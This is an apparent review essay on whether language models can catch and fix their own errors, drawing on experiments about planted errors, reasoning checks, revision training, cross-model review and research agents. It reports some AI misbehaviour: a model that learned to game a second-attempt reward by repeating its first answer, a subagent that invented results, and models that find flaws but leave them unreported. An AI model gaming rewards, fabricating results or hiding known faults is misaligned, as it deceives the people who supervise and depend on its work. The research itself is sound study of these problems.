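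This result is about avoiding new mistakes rather than repairing old ones, because a turn counted as right if the model updated the total correctly, even if the previous turn's total was wrong. It is also consistent with the poor recovery from planted thoughts, because Sinha and colleagues put the errors in earlier answers and left the model free to reason afresh. Reasoning seems to protect a model better from bad answers in its history than from bad text in its current reasoning.

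### Corrections that don't appear in the reasoning

A reasoning model can also recover from a planted error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four models. They then checked the conclusion of the reasoning separately from the final answer.

Three of DeepSeek's R1 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often gave the right final answer after reaching the wrong conclusion in their reasoning. This happened on 55% to 78% of the school math problems and 41% to 59% of the harder ones. On school math, they openly corrected the mistake in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the mistake in 42.7% of the school math problems and 81.9% of the harder ones.

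The models could have recovered because they remembered the answers from their training data, or because they ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. They still recovered on new problems that the researchers wrote to test for memory. They also recovered when the researchers hid the original question or made the final answer begin "Based on my thinking above". These checks make both explanations less likely, though a model might still redo part of the calculation from the numbers in its reasoning.

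The researchers then looked for a signal of this hidden correction inside the networks. They took the average internal activity while a model wrote a correct answer after faulty reasoning, and subtracted the average while it wrote a correct answer after sound reasoning. In two of the models, the words most strongly associated with this difference included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". Adding the difference to a model's internal activity made the model better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse.

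Tsui found another such signal in two small models without reasoning training by comparing their activity when an error was in their own answer and when it was in the user's message. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards its pattern for errors in the user's message raised the share of planted school math errors it corrected from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random shift of the same size raised it to only 2.8%. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the activity in this direction, so the word must improve correction in some other way.

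These experiments show that models can have an ability to correct errors even when their ordinary output doesn't reveal it. The largest model in either experiment had 32 billion parameters, so the results leave open whether this hidden ability grows with scale.

### How planted errors differ from a model's own

Models recover far less often from their own mistakes than from planted ones. When no errors were planted, Phan and colleagues found that models reached a right answer after wrong reasoning on at most 1.9% of all questions. That figure understates how often models recover, because on most questions the reasoning was right. When the reasoning was wrong, the models recovered 0% to 11% of the time. On school math, the R1 models recovered in 11% of such cases at 8 billion parameters, 7% at 14 billion and 9% at 32 billion, but there were too few cases to show a trend.

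Tsui reached a similar figure by showing each of three small models, in a user's message, errors it had made and left uncorrected. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot formula is uninformative for these errors, because the share corrected in the model's own answer is zero by definition. Tsui treats the result as a lower bound on the share of missed errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some corrections could have come from the models solving the problem again, so the bound is uncertain.

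The gap probably exists mainly because researchers can plant an error in a problem that the model would otherwise solve, while the model's own errors are mostly on problems where its knowledge or reasoning has already failed. Moving one of those errors into the user's message doesn't supply the missing knowledge or reasoning. The 64.5% blind spot therefore can't be used to estimate how many of its real mistakes a model could fix with the right prompt.

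Models can be worse at catching their own errors than planted errors of exactly the same form. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. Some of the training examples contained a planted mistake, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on errors made by versions of the models trained only on correct solutions.

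| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The planted errors resembled natural ones. For multiplication, the program that produced them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of each model's natural errors. But planted and natural errors differed in when they occurred. A natural error occurs where the model assigns the highest probability to a wrong step, so the model may well repeat that step when trying to correct it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did this in a quarter of its failed corrections in multiplication.

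This also weakens the case for Tsui's fine-tuning as a remedy. The fine-tuned Llama model corrected many more planted errors, but Tsui did not report how many of its natural errors it corrected. The models that Wu and colleagues trained were much smaller and the tasks much narrower, so larger models may transfer the skill better. Testing this would require comparing how well models of several sizes correct their natural errors, but those errors differ between models, which is why researchers planted errors in the first place.

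## Reasoning models that correct themselves before answering

A reasoning model can reach an answer, check it and replace it before the user sees anything. A second-pass test counts the result as the first answer, so it doesn't measure the corrections the model has already made. If models now correct most of their mistakes at this stage, self-correction could improve while the gain from a second pass stays small, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on BBEH. Whether this has happened depends on what models learn in training and how often checks during reasoning change an answer.

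### Training a model to improve on its first attempt

The most direct approach is to train the model to revise its first answer. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash for competition problems from the MATH benchmark and Gemini 1.0 Pro for programming.

The first approach was to fine-tune the model on its own pairs of attempts. The table shows the results on 500 MATH problems, as percentages of all 500. Self-Refine prompts a model to write feedback on its answer and then revise the answer.

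| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| None, with Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on successful repairs | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers to keep | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
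| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning on successful repairs taught the model to change its answers but not when to leave them alone. Adding right answers to the paired examples stopped the second attempt from changing any result. As training on the paired examples went on, the model also got better at repairing a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at repairing its own new ones. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between planted and natural errors.

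Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model writes its own answers during training, so it trains on the mistakes it currently makes. The training strengthens whatever earned a reward. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction does.

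SCoRe prevents this in two stages. The first stage rewards right second attempts and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts, scoring a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, and adds a bonus for improvement:

**reward for second attempt = second score + α × (second score − first score).**

If α is 2, the two attempts together score 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1, which makes a correction score higher than two right answers. In principle, this could reward a bad first attempt. There was no sign of that on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

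SCoRe raised the net gain on MATH from −11.2 points to +4.4. Almost all of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers, 7 instead of 79, while repairs rose only from 23 to 29. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the net gain rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points. Most of that improvement came from repairs, which rose from 13 to 25, while spoiled answers fell from 8 to 5.

The 15.6-point figure overstates what training added. The review prompt included the sentence "There might be an error in the solution above", and hints of this kind had lowered earlier models' accuracy. Self-Refine prompts reduced the untrained model's loss from 11.2 points to 1, which left SCoRe with an advantage of about 5 points. Reinforcement learning on a single attempt also raised first-attempt accuracy to 61.8%, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's accuracy after two attempts. That model then lost 2.4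 points on a second attempt, much less than the untrained model's 11.2. Ordinary training for right answers may therefore make revision less harmful even if it doesn't teach a model to revise.

SCoRe's revisions also raised accuracy more than extra independent solutions did. Majority voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 solutions, each revised once by the model, raised it by 10.5. This is better evidence for revision than most second-pass tests provide, because both methods generated 32 solutions per problem.

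### How rewards for right answers produced checking

DeepSeek's R1 learned to check its work without a separate second attempt. DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, explains that DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning for R1-Zero and rewarded it by fixed rules. These rules rewarded correct final answers, working code, and use of the required format, but not checking.

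The training algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, use the same algorithm and give its central formula:

**advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.**

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If attempts that include a check or a restart are right more often, checks and restarts will become more common. When all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

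The same rule can preserve useless checks, because every part of a correct attempt gets the same credit, including a check that changed nothing. Rewards for accuracy and format also don't penalise extra length.

Reinforcement learning probably built on checking that models already did. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Verification Dilemma* that models already check their work occasionally after pre-training, though usually to little effect. They argue that reinforcement learning makes these checks more frequent and apparently more effective.

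R1 also learned from examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore started R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1's habit of checking its work could have come from those examples as well as from the rewards.

### Training models to judge their own answers

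If rewarding models for right answers also taught them to recognise wrong ones, training them to solve problems should also make them better at judging solutions. Chen and colleagues tested this on three Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each to solve math problems, and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. The training examples for judging contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so approving everything would have been correct only half the time.

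The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks, average solution length in tokens, and accuracy at judging solutions written by a separate 7-billion-parameter R1 Qwen model.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving accuracy, trained to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Solving accuracy, trained to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Solution length, trained to solve | 1,604 | 3,273 | 4,458 |
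| Solution length, trained to judge | 1,227 | 1,936 | 1,152 |
| Judging accuracy, before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Judging accuracy, trained to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judging accuracy, trained to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

Training models to solve problems did not reliably make them better at judging solutions. Models trained to judge, however, solved problems about as accurately as those trained to solve, and wrote shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because they wrote less text checking things that didn't affect the answer. They also report that combining both kinds of training worked better than training only to solve.

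The gap in judging accuracy between the two kinds of training was 16 points in the smallest model and less than 1 point in the largest. Larger models may therefore learn more about judging from ordinary training. But three small models aren't enough to establish that trend, and the solutions they judged were not their own.

### How often visible checks change an answer

Reasoning models often keep reasoning after reaching an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what the extra reasoning adds in eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 solutions from each model on five sets of math problems, including AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Another language model marked every place where the reasoning reached a candidate answer, and human raters judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

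More than 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next ended with the same answer or another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

A model can be good at checking its answers even if most of its checks only confirm them. Suppose its first answer is right on 80 of 100 problems, and it checks every answer three times. If the first check corrects all 20 wrong answers, the other 280 of the 300 checks will only confirm an answer, so a perfect checker would have a confirmation rate of 93%.

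Long and colleagues also studied checks of intermediate steps, using GPT-5 to classify the reflective steps of four reasoning models as rechecks of an earlier result or changes of strategy. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result, including checks that missed a real mistake. When a person classified 1,000 reflective steps, 428 were rechecks that confirmed the earlier result, 54 were rechecks that corrected something and 518 were changes of strategy.

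The share of checks that confirm earlier work also depends on which checks researchers count. In a separate collection of about 10,000 rechecks, mostly on older competition problems, roughly 30% corrected something. Both research groups found that models reflected more on easier problems, where they had less to correct.

Removing the checks gives a better idea of how much they help. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first candidate answer. Whenever the model began a recheck, Long and colleagues inserted a sentence telling it to move on. Both groups also tried allowing checks only where they seemed more likely to help. The table shows average accuracy, with the reduction in reasoning length in brackets.

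| Model and text removed | Uncut | All cut | Selective cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after first candidate | 84.7% | 80.9% (30%) | 81.8% (25%) |
| Qwen3-8B, rechecks | 81.0% | 79.6% (11%) | 81.4% (9%) |
| R1 Qwen 7B, rechecks | 66.7% | 64.2% (11%) | 65.8% (8%) |
| QwQ-32B, rechecks | 82.9% | 81.2% (13%) | 83.5% (9%) |

The losses are small in percentage points but large relative to the models' few remaining errors. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate raised its error rate from 15.3% to 19.1%, so the later reasoning had removed about a fifth of its errors. On MATH500, stopping there raised the error rate from 2.6% to 5.6%, so the later reasoning had removed more than half. Some of the loss may have come from the small model that detected the candidates stopping the reasoning too early. By the same calculation, rechecks removed 7% to 9% of errors in the three models that Long and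 colleagues tested.

These figures probably understate how much models correct themselves while reasoning. Kang and colleagues counted everything before the first candidate answer as the first try, even if the model had already abandoned several approaches. Long and colleagues did not intervene when models changed strategy, and the models sometimes resumed checking after the inserted sentence.

The selective cuts suggest that models could skip many checks without becoming less accurate. Long and colleagues compared each new recheck with the 30 most similar ones in their collection, and suppressed it if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. Average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

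### What training changes in the reasoning

Kang and colleagues also compared two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The training mainly improved the first candidate answer, whose accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points respectively. The contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. But both models had already learned long reasoning from R1's output, so the comparison doesn't show what effect reinforcement learning had when checking first became common in R1-Zero.

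Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on solutions cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, while keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on the longest solutions instead of the shortest raised final accuracy by an average of 4 points, but only 0.3 of those points came from reflection after the first answer. They suggest that the extra reflection in the training solutions exposed the models to more ways to solve each problem.

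They then varied the share of training solutions in which a check repaired a wrong answer, while the checks in the other solutions only confirmed a right one. Llama followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one 5.0% of the time when no training solutions contained repairs, and 5.3% when all of them did. For Qwen, the rate fell from 4.1% to 3.6%. These results are evidence against the idea that models fail to correct themselves mainly because their training data contain too few corrections, though even the solutions without repairs contained plenty of checking.

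### What a prompted second pass still adds

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called CorrectBench to test several revision methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. They conclude that reasoning models, among which they count DeepSeek-V3 and R1, gain little from further correction and take much longer.

Tie and colleagues classed DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model because DeepSeek had trained it on reasoning patterns from R1, including checks, but Tsui counted it among the models without reasoning training. Under methods that used no outside information, the model's accuracy rose slightly on three datasets and fell slightly on others. QwQ-32B, which does write long reasoning before its answer, improved considerably on most of the datasets. The two models therefore don't support a single conclusion about reasoning models.

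The benchmark's largest gains are also doubtful. On GPQA, which consists of hard multiple-choice science questions with four options, Self-Refine raised average accuracy across the tested models from 18.6% to 40.7%. Random guessing would score 25%, so something other than lack of knowledge, such as the answer format, probably lowered the initial scores.

Some newer models let a developer turn reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests three such models in both modes on 170 competition problems. Its own method uses mathematical software, so it isn't intrinsic self-correction, but the paper also tests Self-Refine with up to three rounds. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

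| Model | Reasoning | First answer | After Self-Refine | Net change in right answers | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 44.1% | 50.6% | +11 | 12% |
| | On | 88.8% | 83.5% | −9 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Off | 22.9% | 39.4% | +28 | 21% |
| | On | 50.6% | 60.6% | +17 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 36.5% | 36.5% | 0 | 0% |
| | On | 37.6% | 41.2% | +6 | 6% |

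All three models gave better first answers with reasoning on than Self-Refine produced with reasoning off. The difference was 38 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is consistent with models now doing work before the first answer that they once left to a second pass, but reasoning also gives a model more room to solve the problem in the first place.

Zou and colleagues ran each test only once, so the small differences should be treated with caution. They also lack a reliable equal-compute baseline. Their method of choosing among three fresh solutions scored 11 points below DeepSeek-V4-Flash's single answer with reasoning on, and an ordinary majority vote would be unlikely to score that much lower.

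### Three explanations for a small gain

A second pass may add little because the first answers leave few errors to fix. GPT-5.4-mini's results fit this explanation well. Its gain from Self-Refine fell from 16.5 to 10.0 points when reasoning was on, but Self-Refine removed about a fifth of its errors in both cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an extreme example because, with reasoning on, it solved all 120 problems in four of the five sets. Revision could not improve those answers, and it made six of them wrong.

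Another possibility is that the model has already made the checks that a second pass would prompt. If so, turning on reasoning should reduce the share of errors that revision removes, not just the gain in points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fits this prediction. It had 19 wrong answers left to fix on the fifth set, but Self-Refine still produced a net loss of three. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training reduced the gain from self-checking, which is also consistent with this explanation.

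Room to improve does not explain the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its accuracy before revision was nearly the same with reasoning on or off, yet revision helped only with reasoning on. With reasoning off, Self-Refine left its score unchanged on all five sets, which suggests that the model kept almost all its answers. The amount of reasoning may explain part of the difference between models, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash used a high reasoning setting and the other two used a low one.

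None of these researchers tried a more direct test, which would stop the reasoning at the first candidate answer and then prompt a second pass. If the second pass recovered the accuracy lost by stopping early, the prompted review would have the same effect as the model's own checks.

The remaining errors may also be ones that the model can't recognise, however often it checks. If so, more help should fix errors that ordinary revision misses. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.6% with Zou and colleagues' full method, compared with 39.4% with Self-Refine. A more structured review with mathematical software could therefore fix many of the errors that Self-Refine missed.

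DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning on did not improve overall with the same method. On the hardest set, its score rose only from 31 to 32 out of 50. Most of the errors left after its own reasoning also remained after a review with outside tools. The results don't show whether the model failed to detect these errors or detected them but couldn't find the right answer.

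## What the trends imply for systems that check their own work

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and acting on the result. It may work for hours without a person reading each step, so its reliability depends partly on whether it catches its own mistakes. Predicting this for future models means projecting first accuracy, fix rate and damage rate, the three quantities in the accuracy identity.

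### How far each quantity can be projected

The evidence of improvement is strongest for accuracy on the first attempt, which has risen so much on fixed tests that benchmarks such as GSM8K are now too easy to be useful. But people give better models harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, reports that they delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Accuracy on the work people delegate may therefore rise more slowly than benchmark scores.

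The damage rate is probably falling. In Yang and colleagues' data, the larger model had a lower rate in 12 of the 18 possible comparisons between models in the same family. The rate also fell over three versions of GPT Sol on Hwang and colleagues' simulator problems. But it is unclear how fast it is falling, because studies of old and new models used different questions and prompts.

The fix rate shows no clear trend. It was higher in the larger model in 10 of the 18 comparisons, about what chance would give. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, it rose on MMLU and fell on GSM8K and BoolQ. A forecast of the net gain from self-correction therefore depends mostly on what the forecaster assumes about the fix rate.

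### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the model completes all 100 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts (0.99^100).

Now suppose the model reviews every step before going on. If the review fixes 25% of errors and damages nothing, accuracy per step rises to 99.25%, and the chance of a clean finish rises to 47%. The result is very different with the rates calculated for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on open-ended BBEH, where it fixed 9% of its errors and spoiled 0.5% of its right answers:

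**0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.09 = 98.6% per step,**

which gives a 24% chance of a clean finish. The review would repair one error in about every 1,100 steps and introduce one in about every 200.

| Accuracy per step | No review | 25% fixed, none damaged | 9% fixed, 0.5% damaged | Break-even damage rate, 9% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.47% |
| 99% | 37% | 47% | 24% | 0.09% |
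| 99.9% | 90% | 93% | 55% | 0.009% |

If a model gets 99% of steps right and its review fixes 9% of the wrong ones, the review improves accuracy only if it breaks fewer than about one in 1,100 correct steps. At 99.9% accuracy and the same fix rate, the limit is about one in 11,000.

The 24% figure is probably too low, because Gemini's rates came from tasks on which its initial accuracy was only 81%. A step that a model gets right 99% of the time is easier, so the model is less likely to abandon a right answer. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones on Humanity's Last Exam but only 0.5% on logical formulas. Easy questions don't guarantee a low damage rate, though, since revision made 5% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers wrong on the four problem sets it had solved completely.

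Even a very low damage rate may not be low enough. Qwen2.5-72B spoiled 0.1% of its right answers on GSM8K and fixed 7.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates, reviewing would leave the chance of finishing 100 steps at about 36%, which is no improvement. Showing that a model is below the break-even rate would also take a large test. For 95% confidence that the damage rate is under 0.09%, the model would have to review about 3,300 right answers without spoiling any. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra's low damage rate comes from 153 right answers.

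Reviewing less often limits the damage. If the model reviewed the finished work once, and still fixed 9% of wrong results and broke 0.5% of correct ones, the chance of success would rise from 37% to 42%. But finding one bad step among a hundred is harder than judging a single step, so the model could fix far fewer than 9% of wrong results.

### Two projections

The best case for optimism is that models could make fewer errors on the first pass, even if the second pass becomes no more useful. Halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% would raise the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error from 37% to 61%, a bigger gain than from a review that fixed a quarter of all errors and introduced none. Some of that improvement would come from self-correction during reasoning, which removed about a fifth of Qwen3-8B's errors in Kang and colleagues' tests. Training can also make revision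 safer, as Kumar and colleagues' SCoRe method did. If revision never introduced errors, fixing even 9% of them would raise the chance of an error-free finish from 37% to 40%.

Under the pessimistic projection, models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be those they are least able to recognise. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and would recognise 60 of them on review. Its developer then trains it to check its work while reasoning, which removes 54 of those 60. The model now makes 46 errors and would recognise only 6. Its error rate has fallen by more than half, but the share of errors it would catch on review has dropped from 60% to 13%.

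Lu and colleagues found that stronger models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, and *Mind the Gap* found that errors from larger models were harder to detect. Li's error depth hypothesis predicts something similar, but the evidence for it is much thinner. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6 Astra are exceptions to this pattern, since revision still removed at least a fifth of their errors.

Both projections could be right, because models could finish more tasks correctly while their reviews of their own work become less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

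### Why a low error rate is not evidence of self-monitoring

To monitor its own work, a model has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose system A makes 10 errors in 1,000 steps and flags 5 of them, while system B makes 5 errors and flags none. Each leaves 5 errors unflagged. If both then make 100 errors per 1,000 steps on an unfamiliar task and A still flags half, A leaves 50 unflagged and B leaves 100, which nobody could have predicted from B's low error rate on familiar work.

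A model can give more right answers without getting better at declining questions it would get wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor on factual questions that models had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Its net score, which accounts for wrong answers, was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

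### Having a second model write the final answer

If a model can't detect its own remaining errors, an obvious remedy is to have a different model review its work. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested this on 48 pairs of open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. (This is not the Zhang who audited 29 open models.) One model answered a question in math, general knowledge, programming or reasoning. The other read the question and the full answer, then either kept the answer or corrected it. Each pair was tested in both roles, which gave 96 combinations.

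Reviews can look very effective when compared only with the first model's answers. Review by Qwen3-8B raised Llama-3.1-8B's math accuracy by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B working alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the reviewed answers. The review had passed on only some of what Qwen3-8B already knew, which Zhang and Shrestha call capability transfer. They count a review as adding verification only if the result is more accurate than the stronger model working alone.

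| Average result | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the first model's accuracy | +7.6 points | −1.6 points |
| Change from the stronger model's accuracy | −3.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Combinations that beat the stronger model | 1 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Reviewer's right answers that survived a wrong first answer | 40% | 17% |
| Computing cost, compared with the stronger model alone | 2.8 times | 2.6 times |

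Most of the loss comes from the questions in the fourth row, which the reviewer answered correctly on its own and the first model got wrong. After reading the wrong answer, even a stronger reviewer gave the right one only 40% of the time. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to list the primes up to 31 but stopped at 29. Qwen3-8B had counted them correctly on its own, but it copied the short list when it reviewed Llama's solution.

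Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer before considering the other model's solution didn't help it keep its right answers. In four combinations, reviewers kept 55% of their right answers with that prompt and 61% with the original. The other solution was already in the text they were reading, and it often changed the answer they committed to.

Self-review barely changed accuracy, which stayed within five questions of the score without review in each set of 500. When reviewers saw their own answer instead of the other model's, they kept 99.8% of the same group of right answers in math and 91% in general knowledge. For these models, reviewing their own work therefore wasted computation, while reviewing another model's work often made them lose right answers they already had.

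It worked better to have the second model answer independently. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small program for each pair of models to choose between the two answers, based on features such as their length and the probabilities the models had given to the words. This beat the stronger model by 1.2 points on average, at 1.9 times its cost. Always choosing the better answer would have added 7.6 points. In math and knowledge, training the program took about a thousand questions with known answers. Choosing the answer whose words had the higher average log-probability required no such training, but it scored 3.7 points below the stronger model.

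These results matter most for the strongest available model, because any reviewer will be weaker or about equal. Weaker reviewers significantly lowered accuracy in 22 of 48 combinations, including 10 of the 13 in which the two models were at least 14 points apart. When the gap was under 8 points, accuracy rose in 7 of 26 combinations and fell in 7. The reviewers that raised accuracy were better than the others at leaving the stronger model's right answers alone, but no better at fixing its errors.

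The study included no closed frontier models, and reasoning was off in nearly all the tests. In two math tests with reasoning on, the reviewed answers were still about 3 points less accurate than the answers the reviewer gave on its own.

### Having a second model look for faults

A reviewer that only lists faults can't overwrite a right answer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested such reviewers on a total of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were the same Claude model in a fresh session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two older Gemini models.

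Given only the finished work, Claude found 27% of the errors per review on average and GPT-5.4 found 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, found 24%, so a reviewer from a different developer did not always find more errors.

Two reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, which could account for the gain. On the 29 pieces of work where the mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

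The models' blind spots partly overlapped. Two reviews by Claude had on average 52% of their combined findings in common, compared with 37% to 46% for Claude and a model from another developer. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, but would have been expected to find about 96 if each had missed errors independently of the other. Song also cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If that continues, a second model will become less useful as both models improve, even if they come from different developers.

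The experiment has serious weaknesses. A program matched findings to errors partly by keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the round that found 56. The records of Claude's reviews don't include its original output, so nobody can check whether they match it. Every mixed pair still found more errors than every pair of Claude reviews, but these pairs reused the same few runs. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones a strong model makes.

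### Frontier systems on long tasks

Agents working on real projects can run code and look things up, so their corrections aren't intrinsic. But their records show how often a model with these advantages still leaves problems for people to solve.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its agents' success rates rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

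That figure doesn't measure how often the agents missed their own mistakes, because researchers may also step in to add information or change the goal. When no one intervened, the agent may have caught its errors or made none. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. The safest reading is that agents still need supervision on tasks of this length, despite rising success rates.

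In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for use of the model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers by the standards of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

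The agents were often good at catching specific mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent (a helper session started by the main agent) invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five. In another case, a new experiment seemed to reverse one paper's main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

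The agents also had a separate session review each draft with a conference review form. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. For example, one objected to "hand-picked" test cases, which an expert also criticised. But the reviews mostly rated the papers "Weak Reject", which was too lenient, and they listed the decisive problems alongside many minor ones.

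Finding these problems didn't lead the agents to fix them. They usually added caveats or narrowed their claims, and neither tried a new approach. One agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and every round ended in "Weak Reject". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they didn't stop for lack of money. Repairing a flawed research design takes a new idea, and the agents didn't come up with one from a list of faults.

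GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, had similar trouble with one of the two questions. It also received rejections from its AI reviewer and failed to make a new contribution, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

Two papers are too few to measure how well agents review their own research. Both papers were bad, so the agents may have recognized bad work, or they may reject every paper they review. The human graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues have published most of the material so that other experts can judge it.

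### Faults a model misses and faults it leaves out

When an agent's report omits a mistake, the agent may have failed to find it, or it may have found the mistake and not reported it. The person reading the report sees only the combined result:

**share of faults reported = share found × share of found faults that the model reports.**

A model that finds 80% of its faults and reports half of those it finds will report 40% of all its faults. If training leads it to report 90% of the faults it finds, it will report 72% of the total, although it has become no better at finding them.

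Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flaws in code unreported. This is one of the most encouraging recent results, and it helps users whatever the cause. But we can't tell from the overall rate whether the model noticed more flaws or reported a larger share of those it noticed.

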